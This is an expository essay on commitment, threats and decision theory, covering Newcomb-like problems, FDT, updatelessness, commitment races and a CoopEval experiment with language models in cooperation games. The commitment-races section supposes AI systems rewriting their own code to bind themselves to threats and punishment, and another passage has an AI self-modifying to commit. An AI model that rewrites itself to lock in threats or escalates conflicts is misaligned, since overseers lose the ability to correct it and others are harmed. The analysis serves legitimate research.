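von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a general result about a leader who commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, to which the other player then chooses a best reply. Taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as the same player's payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the game where both move at once. They are also at least as high as in its correlated equilibria, where the players act on signals from a common random source. The option to randomise is essential. In rock-paper-scissors, a player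 who commits to rock always loses, but one who commits to equal probabilities loses nothing by it. The result also promises nothing to the follower, and in the game above the row player's payoff drops from 2 to about two thirds.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Committing to an action first doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other player defects whatever that action is. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because an agent needs only some control over its own options, but conditional commitments are much more powerful and can resolve the dilemma.

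But conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids this by having each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action. An advertisement is admissible only if it sets a price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

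They illustrate the idea with a divorce that has the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where mutual defection brings 0. Each spouse may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know one another's types. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everybody else, like a copy-recognising program, but they check type instead of text. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 2. If one switched to a tough lawyer, both sides would be aggressive and each spouse would get 0. A spouse who instead went without a lawyer would get no more than 0.

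Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program equilibrium covers payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. Kalai and colleagues extend it to payoffs that require coordinated randomising. For any finite two-player game, they construct a single set of commitment devices with which every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least their minimax payoff is an equilibrium payoff. The devices are voluntary, so a player can always ignore them and play the original game. If a player does this, the other player's device can't react to the action chosen.

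The extension matters in a game where two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. Players who randomise independently can average at most 3.125 each, but they would average 5 each if they chose at random which one of them fights. They can do this without an outside coin if each player's device contains a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the result is below one half, the first player fights and the second relinquishes. Otherwise, the second fights and the first relinquishes. As long as one player has picked a number at random, the other can't influence the result. If either device specifies a different plan, both players fight.

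Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart. The players must also choose the same plan from a possibly infinite set, which is hard to imagine without some prior discussion. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds the practical objection that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the devices to games where agents have private information, which they can agree to disclose under certain conditions.

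### Agents that know they will change their minds

An agent that can't use a lawyer or a bet to commit itself has only its word, and its self-knowledge may make that worthless. In the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would receive the money by morning, whether or not she later drank the toxin. By the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, and the rules forbid her to create one by making a bet. If she knows that she always does what is best at the time, then she knows at midnight that she won't drink, so she can't intend to.

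The hitchhiker in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has the same problem. He is stranded in the desert without cash, and a driver will take him to town if he will pay her when they arrive. He knows that he wouldn't pay once in town, because paying would then gain him nothing. He is also a poor liar, so the driver can tell and leaves him in the desert, even though he would gladly have given the money in exchange for the ride.

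If the driver judges only sincerity, a hitchhiker who wrongly believes that he will pay gets the lift and keeps his money. If she can read his decision procedure, as she could if he were a program with public source code, his mistaken belief doesn't help him. In the toxin puzzle, the billionaire pays for the intention alone, so a person who doesn't foresee that she will change her mind about drinking the toxin can win the money.

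According to Fumagalli, several philosophers, including Kavka, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, have drawn on cases like these to argue that people who follow the theory of rational choice satisfy their own preferences less well than they would by following some other theory. Gauthier and McClennen favoured resolute choice, in which an agent that has adopted the best available plan carries it out even when a particular step goes against its preferences at the time. A resolute agent would drink the toxin, so it can intend to drink it.

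Once the money is hers, it is hard to say what reason she has to drink. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) considers the suggestion that a resolution is a promise to oneself, which creates a new reason. It also mentions the psychologist George Ainslie's "private side bets", in which a person stakes her confidence in her future resolutions on keeping this one. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects both the promise argument and Gauthier's argument that drinking is rational because intending to drink was rational. He denies that intending to drink amounts to making such a promise. A promise to oneself also has the weakness of Schelling's bet, since the person to whom a promise is made can cancel it, and here she is also the one who wants to be released. Ainslie's stake is more substantial, but it may be too small when the temptation is large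 and unlikely to recur.

Another reply is that an agent should choose among policies rather than single acts. Hitchhikers with a policy of paying get out of the desert, so an updateless agent pays, and so does an agent following FDT if the driver accurately predicts its procedure. Critics answer that this shows only that it is good to be someone who pays. Once in town, the hitchhiker already has the benefit, and whether he pays cannot affect whether the driver stopped.

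The hitchhiker can accept that criticism and still try to change himself. If he could take a pill in the desert that would make him pay later, even under CDT he should take it, because it would cause the driver to stop. An AI system might do the same by rewriting its code. This avoids the dispute about rationality, but the agent must have a way to change itself and must use it before the driver decides. The agent is also bound by the change afterwards. Suppose the hitchhiker learns on the way that the driver strands travellers deliberately so that she can charge them for the rescue. He will still pay, even though travellers' reputation for paying is what makes stranding them profitable.

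### Threats

Some threats are only warnings, as when a shop announces that it will match a competitor's price cut because matching it would be in the shop's interest. Schelling was more interested in threats to do something that would hurt both sides. Someone who makes such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the event, and so needs a commitment to make it credible.

Whether that commitment is worth making depends on what the threatener knows about the victim. Suppose a blackmailer demands $10,000, and carrying out the threat would cost him $5,000. If the victim gives in with probability *y*, the commitment is worth 10,000*y* − 5,000(1 − *y*) to him, which is positive when *y* is above 1/3. He therefore has reason to threaten someone known to give in half the time, but not someone known never to give in. If most people give in, though, he will also threaten someone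 who never does but can't show it, and both will lose.

The victim therefore needs to commit visibly before the blackmailer does. Schelling's examples include numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver makes any threat from the driver pointless. Genuine obstinacy or inability to understand threats may work even better because it is more convincing. It is also dangerous, because a threatener who fails to notice it may commit himself anyway.

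Parfit gave an extreme example of this. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The police are on their way but will take fifteen minutes. Giving in may not save the family, because the robber might kill the witnesses. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational, and tells the robber to go ahead. The robber can see that no threat will now get the safe open, so his best course is to escape before the police come.

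Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The drug helps because its effect is obvious, the man can't reverse it while the robber is there, and the robber, who made his threat first, is still free to drop it. If the robber had bound himself to carry out the threat, the drug would have removed the only way of stopping him.

### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents may commit themselves far too early if they care only about the consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves, unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. Each therefore wants to commit itself before it learns what the others have committed to.

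An agent moves first if it commits before learning of the other agent's commitment, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. It can learn of the other's commitment just by thinking about how the other reasons, so thinking longer risks discovering a commitment that it will then have to accommodate. The agents would benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing while it knows less.

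The results could be disastrous even if all the agents want to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they differ over what counts as bullying. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly get. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, of which the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If each has committed to the solution that favours it, the first demands about 67 and the second demands 50, which is more than the 100 units available, so they fight.

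People seldom ruin themselves in this way, but Kokotajlo argues that this is because they are bad at committing themselves. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until she got candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to do it. An AI system might be able to bind itself by altering its code. Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

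*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, originally argued that an agent can escape the race by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that a suitable arrangement can keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from ending in disaster.

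### Making clashes less costly

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed arrangements of this kind under the name of safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define one as a transformation *f* of the players' programs such that, for every combination of programs *p*,

U(*f*(*p*)) ≥ U(*p*)

for every player, with at least one player strictly better off for some *p*. The players don't have to agree on who should give way, or even know how their programs would have behaved. They agree only that, whatever would have happened, something at least as good for everyone will happen instead. DiGiovanni and colleagues achieve this through renegotiation. The programs work out the result they were heading for, and if it is wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for both.

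Suppose two programs playing Chicken brake hard when they detect that both would go straight, and each gets a payoff of 0.5. In the blind equilibrium above, each commits half the time, so a quarter of all meetings end in a crash. Replacing those crashes with hard braking raises the average payoff from 2 to 2.125.

This calculation assumes that the drivers commit no more often than before, even though committing has become less dangerous. If they adjust, the new equilibrium is where 0.5*p* + 4(1 − *p*) equals *p* + 3(1 − *p*), which makes *p* equal to 2/3. They now clash four times in nine, and their average payoff falls to about 1.67, so reducing the danger has made both drivers worse off.

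Oesterheld and Conitzer's version guards against this by giving the players' delegates altered payoffs. A delegate told to treat hard braking as a crash has the same reason to yield as before. The guarantee then depends on delegates playing games with the same structure in the same way, and on players not responding by choosing more aggressive delegates. Renegotiating programs must be able to read each other, and whether a player should submit one depends on how they expect the others to respond. Even if all these conditions hold, the drivers have only made their clashes less harmful and still haven't settled who yields.

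### Contracts and mediators for language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models use commitments when someone else enforces them. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each model to maximise its own points. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which individual incentives lead to a poor joint result. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

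In one condition, a player could delegate its move to a mediator whose full plan was public. A mediator that cooperates if both players delegate, and defects if only one does, works like the flexible lawyer. In another condition, players could sign a contract for payments that depended on their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a contract requiring a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2 would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Each model proposed its own mediator or contract, all of them voted, and they then played the game with the winning proposal available.

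For comparison, the researchers had models play repeatedly with the same partner, or with changing partners, in which case the models could see each partner's past behaviour. The table gives average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a calculation in which the more successful models become more common. The researchers could not run this calculation for changing partners.

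| Condition | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner, repeated | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with their records | 0.32 | – |
| Changing partners, with their records and those of their past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Mediators and contracts led the models to cooperate more without changing their goals, and the models mostly cited their own payoffs as reasons to cooperate. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Since the experimenters enforced the winning plan, the results show that models can design and use commitments, but not that they would keep a promise they were free to break. Repeating the game needs no enforcement, and it worked almost as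 well once the less successful models became rare.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts and long enough repetition can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, though universal defection remains an equilibrium. The differences in the first column therefore reflect how well the models handled each arrangement. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous to models that defected. GPT-4o did worst with mediators, averaging 0.24. In some cases it identified the best action but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable".

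## Newcomb-like problems and the cost of knowing too much

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes its prediction before the agent chooses, so committing at that point is too late to help. But the agent's knowledge can still affect the result. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box because doing so is evidence that the box is full. If the agent already has all the evidence its choice could provide, it no longer has that reason and may lose the million.

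### The tickle defence

Philosophers first studied this effect because it seemed to keep EDT from making a mistake. Suppose again that smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it.

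Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people have the lesion, which produces an urge to smoke. Of the people with the lesion, 450 feel the urge, as do 50 of those without it. The smoking rate is 80% among people who feel the urge and 20% among those who don't, whether or not they have the lesion.

| | Smokers who have the lesion | Abstainers who have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | 370 of 500 (74%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |
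| **People with the urge** | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| **People without the urge** | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

An agent that knows nothing about its own urges has to use the first row, where smoking is strong evidence of the lesion. By EDT's formula, smoking is worth $265,800 and abstaining $735,200, so the agent abstains. An agent that notices the urge can use the second row. The urge is itself evidence of the lesion, and the agent's chance of having the lesion is 90% whether or not it smokes. Smoking is now worth $109,000 and abstaining $108,000, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does in both cases.

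This argument is called the tickle defence because the urge is like a tickle that reveals the hidden cause. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells argued that a reflective agent doesn't need any special sensation, because a hidden cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent can know. Philosophers call a full description of those beliefs and desires a metatickle. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out the argument in symbols. Let *T* be the metatickle, *C* the hidden cause and *A* the act.

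1. P(*A* | *T* and *C*) = P(*A* | *T* and not *C*). Given the agent's beliefs and desires, the cause makes no further difference to the act.
2. The agent knows its beliefs and desires, so P(*T*) = 1 and therefore P(*A* | *C*) = P(*A* | not *C*).
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so P(*C* | *A*) = P(*C* | not *A*). The act is no evidence of the cause, or of anything else the cause produces.

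### Losing the million through self-knowledge

Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, where the hidden cause is whatever feature of the agent the predictor examined. If the agent knows its beliefs and desires, and the feature affects its choice only through them, then taking one box gives it no new evidence about the prediction. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever probability the agent gives to the opaque box being full. So it takes both, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

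If the predictor is 99% accurate, this agent averages $11,000, while an EDT agent with less self-knowledge averages $990,000. The extra self-knowledge gained the agent $1,000 in the smoking problem but costs it $979,000 here. Eells didn't count this as an objection, because he thought taking both boxes was rational and wanted EDT to recommend it.

However, the argument requires a great deal of self-knowledge. Let *g* be the probability that the box is full if the agent takes one box, minus the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. Under EDT, taking one box is better whenever 1,000,000*g* is more than 1,000, or *g* is above 0.001. With a 99% accurate predictor, *g* starts at 0.98. If self-knowledge reduces it to 0.01, the agent still takes one box. The premises of the tickle defence therefore have to be almost exactly true, and critics have questioned each of them.

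The argument assumes that the cause works only through beliefs and desires. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Smoking would then be evidence of the gene even for someone who knew their desires perfectly. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, accepts Ahmed's reply that the real choice is whether to try to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. A predictor might also look at the agent's decision rule. Eells assumed that the common cause has no significant effect on this rule. That is doubtful in Newcomb's problem, because EDT and CDT agents with the same beliefs and desires can choose differently. But an agent that also knew its rule could include it in the metatickle.

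The premise that the agent knows its own beliefs and desires is harder to defend. The same commentary points out that decision theory doesn't require such knowledge, and that the two-module agent in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* lacks it. The commentary gives an example in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Other people have at most a weak desire to smoke. Because carriers always smoke, an agent that can't tell which kind of person it is will treat abstaining as strong evidence that it lacks the gene. EDT therefore tells people with only a weak desire to smoke that they should abstain.

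This example also avoids an objection that Yudkowsky and Soares make to the usual smoking problem. They argue that if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that EDT relies on would not exist. In the revised example, carriers smoke even if they follow EDT.

Ahmed suggests that an agent could discover its desires by deliberating, since it would notice itself becoming confident that it will smoke. According to the commentary, this doesn't work because smoking is still bad news while the agent is only fairly confident, and by the time it is certain, it has already decided.

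Skyrms raised a related difficulty for Newcomb's problem. In his model of deliberation, the link between choice and prediction weakens as the agent becomes surer of what it will do. An agent that leans towards taking one box grows more confident that it will, until *g* falls to 0.001 and the two options look equally good. It then stops deliberating, almost certain to take one box. Huttegger (2023) replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the agent has no reason to stop there. In Huttegger's model, the link keeps weakening as the agent learns about its own inclinations, however sure it is of its choice. The agent always ends up taking both boxes, even if it leans towards one at first.

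That result is less general than it looks. Khan shows that in problems where each option looks worse the more likely the agent is to choose it, the outcome depends on exactly how the link fades. Huttegger also accepts that the link may never disappear if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. A predictor who is right 99% of the time might well have that advantage.

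An agent that knows its beliefs, desires and decision rule may not have worked out what they imply. If so, it learns from its choice the result of a calculation that the predictor has also done. The agent loses the million only if it can come close to predicting its own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly describe the tickle defence as a way of pushing the agent's probability of taking one box down to zero, which makes it take both.

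### Seeing the million

Information about the box can break the link between the agent's choice and the box's contents, even if the agent knows nothing about itself. An EDT agent would therefore decline a free look into the opaque box, but in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem it can't avoid seeing the contents. In that version, the predictor puts in the million if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

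MacDermott and colleagues explain why the words "on seeing both boxes full" matter. If the predictor had to predict the agent's actual choice, an agent could take both boxes whenever it saw the million and only one whenever it didn't. Every prediction would be false, so no predictor could be reliable for that agent. Predicting what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full avoids this contradiction.

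An agent that sees the million is choosing between a certain $1,000,000 and a certain $1,001,000. EDT and CDT both recommend the larger sum. The predictor knows this, so agents following either theory almost always find the box empty, and they average $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million averages $990,010. The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty and the agent takes the $1,000.

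An EDT or CDT agent would bind itself to leaving the $1,000 if it were warned in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the lift in place of the million. They find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes.

### When the agent can compute the prediction

An agent can also learn what is in the box by thinking. In "agent simulates predictor", a problem that decision theorists credit to Gary Drescher, the agent and the predictor are programs, and each has the other's code. The agent has much more computing power. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but it can reason about the program in general terms, much as a person can be sure that a chess engine will capture an undefended queen without repeating the engine's calculations. The boxes are the same as in the original problem, and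 the agent can't see whether the million is there.

Suppose the agent chooses the best act in the light of everything it can work out:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the box is full.
2. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can establish this without running the agent. It only has to see that the agent will compute the prediction and then take both boxes whatever the answer is.
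4. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty. The agent's simulation shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000.

An EDT agent with too little computing power to run the predictor would still regard its choice as evidence about the prediction. It would take one box, and if the predictor could work that out, the agent would get $1,000,000. The more powerful agent gets $999,000 less because it can run the predictor.

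Running the simulation does no harm if the agent doesn't act on the result. An agent that ran it and then took one box regardless would also get the million, provided the predictor could establish that the agent would take one box. But such an agent would have to leave $1,000 behind after proving that the box was full.

### Updatelessness

An updateless agent does this, because it keeps to the policy it would have chosen beforehand. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this changes the usual calculation in two ways. The agent must evaluate a whole rule for responding to observations instead of a single act, and it must ignore its actual observation when doing so. If it compared rules but still assumed that the box in front of it was full, it would again choose a rule of taking both boxes.

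They classify theories by whether they are updateless and by how they connect the agent's choice to the rest of the world:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT without updatelessness | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
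| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, updatelessness alone is enough to make an agent take one box. Even CDT recommends one box when the agent is choosing a rule, because the agent's rule was among the causes of the prediction. FDT's treatment of copies matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, where an updateless CDT agent still defects because its rule doesn't cause the twin's.

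Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009) isolates the updateless idea. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000 only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she asks for the money.

EDT and CDT agents refuse, since paying would make them $100 poorer. But before the toss, with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and refusing had an expected value of zero. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, paying is the better policy when *p* is above 0.505. An updateless agent therefore pays the $100.

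### What the agent has to ignore

The updateless agent believes that the coin landed tails and knows that it will never receive the $10,000, but it still pays for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen. It may also lose a lot of money if the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who threatens damage of $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000, and who makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an agent following FDT refuses. It refuses even after it has received the threat, when refusing is certain to cost it $1,000,000.

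In these cases, the agent knows what to ignore because there was a time before the coin landed or the threat arrived. This is harder when the information comes from calculation. Suppose the predictor in the counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth decimal digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might treat odd and even as equally likely, and would want to commit to paying. Once it has calculated that the digit is odd, it knows the other outcome was never possible. A faster agent might have known the digit before it heard of the offer, and so would never have considered the offer without knowing the digit.

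Such an agent could imagine a less informed version of itself and follow the policy that version would choose, but there is no agreed way to decide what that version should know. If that version knows the digit, it will refuse to pay, and if it doesn't know any arithmetic, it can't work out which policy is best. The same difficulty arises when an agent simulates its predictor, because the prediction is also the result of a calculation. The agent has to settle its policy after it has thought enough to choose a good one but before it has thought too much, and nobody has a settled account of where that point lies.

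An agent following FDT also needs to know what would follow if its procedure had a different output. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the agent could discover this by experiment, the way it could discover the effects of an act. They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute because it needs only information about how rules correlate with results, though the agent would still have to decide what to ignore.

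### The argument from riches

The main argument for taking one box is that one-boxers end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the basic argument for functional decision theory (FDT) as well. They report that the causal decision theorist James Joyce answers that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Someone who takes both boxes and finds $1,000 had a choice between $1,000 and nothing and took the larger amount, while someone who takes one box and finds $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000. In his view, one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them better options, not because they chose better. Joyce compares taking one box to giving up cigarettes in the smoking problem, where abstaining can't remove the lesion that causes cancer.

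Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a predictor is different from a lesion, and they have a good test of the difference. Before the prediction, a CDT agent will accept an offer to bind itself to taking one box, because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill the box, but it will refuse an offer to bind itself to not smoking, because that commitment won't affect its health. They also argue that it counts against a theory if an agent following it would choose to replace it before the next such problem. According to them, Joyce accepts that consequence and holds that it can be rational to want one's later self to choose differently.

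In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether FDT agents do better. Among agents looking at a full transparent box, CDT agents leave with $1,000 more than FDT agents. Among agents already being blackmailed, those who pay $1 to avoid ruin do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes which situations the agents get into. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should take that into account, and that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT. But he denies that this makes refusing to pay the $1 rational.

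An engineer could also keep CDT and change what the agent values. According to Schwarz, a CDT agent that is too proud to submit, even to avoid ruin, will refuse to pay blackmailers, and one that cares about its twin as much as itself will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. His claim that they are rare is weaker for programs whose code others can read.

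Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so under FDT he should have children. A man following CDT takes his own existence for granted, has no children and is happier.

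Another of Schwarz's objections concerns what an agent must imagine when it uses FDT. If FDT recommends one box, then "FDT recommends both boxes" is mathematically false, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that the opaque box was empty and that it contained a million. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent that understands FDT may know exactly what it recommends. FDT is meant to keep such an agent from using this knowledge as a reason to take both boxes, since even an agent that is sure it will take one box is supposed to imagine the opaque box as empty when it considers taking both. Without an account of how to reason from impossible suppositions, nothing guarantees that the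 agent will imagine this.

Both sides accept that any decision theory can lose. A mind reader could give a million dollars to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or only to followers of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They regard Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care why an agent takes one box. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist would call it unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. He sees no neutral definition of fairness under which FDT always wins.

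Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no precise definition of a fair problem, and they use an example to show why one is hard to find. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the FDT agent always receives it, while agents following other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to test each agent against a copy of itself, but they know of no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

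## Predicting one's own choice before making it

The tickle defence requires an agent that can come close to predicting its own choice, but some philosophers hold that an agent should not try to do this while deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent cannot assign a probability to an act it is deliberating about, and Isaac Levi defended the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. On Spohn and Levi's view, her friends may think there is a 70% chance that she will order white, and she may have thought so herself that morning, but she should not assign any probability to ordering white while she is deciding. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes this view from the weaker thesis that she can't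 be certain of her choice.

The strong thesis would affect Newcomb's problem. Suppose that 99% of the people whom the predictor expects to take one box take one, and 99% of those she expects to take both boxes take both. To use EDT's formula, an agent has to convert these figures into the chance that the box is full given each choice, which requires a probability that the predictor expected one box. If that probability is 10%, the agent's own chance of taking one box has to be 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.8%. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes that such cases are not proper decision problems. But if the problem states how accurate the predictor is for each choice, EDT's formula needs no probability for the choice itself.

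### The argument from betting

A common way to measure someone's probabilities is to offer them bets. If 70 cents is the price at which the diner would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, her betting rate for rain is 0.7, and many theorists identify this rate with her probability. Spohn and Levi argue that no method like this works for her own choice.

Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument with numbers. Suppose white wine is worth $4 more to the diner than red. For $10 she can buy a bet that pays $15 if she orders red. The net gain of $5 is more than the $4 she gives up, so she should buy the bet and order red. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 would gain her only $2, so she should decline it. Both bets cost two thirds of what they pay, so a betting rate could not explain why she should accept one and decline the other. If probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability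 for ordering red.

In Levi's argument, a diner who prefers white wine is offered a bet that pays $10 if she orders white. She can buy the bet and then order white, so she loses nothing at any price up to $10. Her betting rate is therefore 1, and if that is also her probability, she is certain that she will order white. Levi holds that an option isn't available to an agent who is certain not to take it. Red is therefore unavailable, and the advice to choose the best available option rules nothing out. Levi avoids this result by giving up the probability. He allows that the diner could have some degree of belief about her order, but he considers it useless for deliberation if she can't use it to calculate expected values.

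### Which premise to reject

Rabinowicz accepts that the diner has no betting rate for her choice, but denies that a probability has to be a betting rate. Offering her money to order red makes her more likely to order it, so the bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure. Hájek rejects the same premise. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it, because the prize might keep him awake.

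Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not interfere with the diner's choice. She agrees to a price for a $1 bet on white before she knows whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. If she thinks the probability that she will order white is 0.7, she expects to lose 10 cents by selling at 60 cents or by buying at 80 cents. If she also has no idea whether she will buy or sell, and judges each price by its worse case, she will accept only 70 cents. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare. As soon as the diner suspects that she will be the buyer, she has an extra reason to order white.

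Rabinowicz argues, against Levi, that the diner's willingness to buy the bet and order white doesn't make her willing to buy the bet considered on its own. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow car may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Levi replies that the diner controls both her bet and her order, so she doesn't doubt that she will order white. If he is right, the price she will pay for the bet reflects her control over the order, and we can infer little from it about how likely she thought that order was.

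Hájek questions two more of Levi's premises. The first is that a rational agent with probabilities for its options must be certain that it will choose rationally. An agent's evidence about its own rationality is rarely strong enough to justify certainty, and even an agent with no doubts about its rationality may still have to work out which choice is rational. The second premise is that being certain of rejecting an option makes it unavailable, but a diner who is certain that she will order white wine can still order red.

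He adds that the thesis has strange consequences. The diner's probability would vanish when she began to deliberate and return when she finished, even if she had learned nothing that undermined it. She might also read a detailed description of somebody's tastes, estimate what that person will order, and then have to drop the estimate when she discovers that she is the person described.

James Joyce agrees that ordinary bets can't reveal these probabilities, but concludes only that they are hard to measure. He also rejects Spohn's premise that probabilities for acts are useless because they play no part in evaluating the options. For Joyce, an agent's growing confidence that it will do something helps bring about the decision, and this confidence is self-justifying because it tends to prove correct. He agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this" is never a reason to do it. Liu and Price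 (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, therefore regard much of the dispute as verbal, since Joyce counts as a belief part of what his opponents call an intention.

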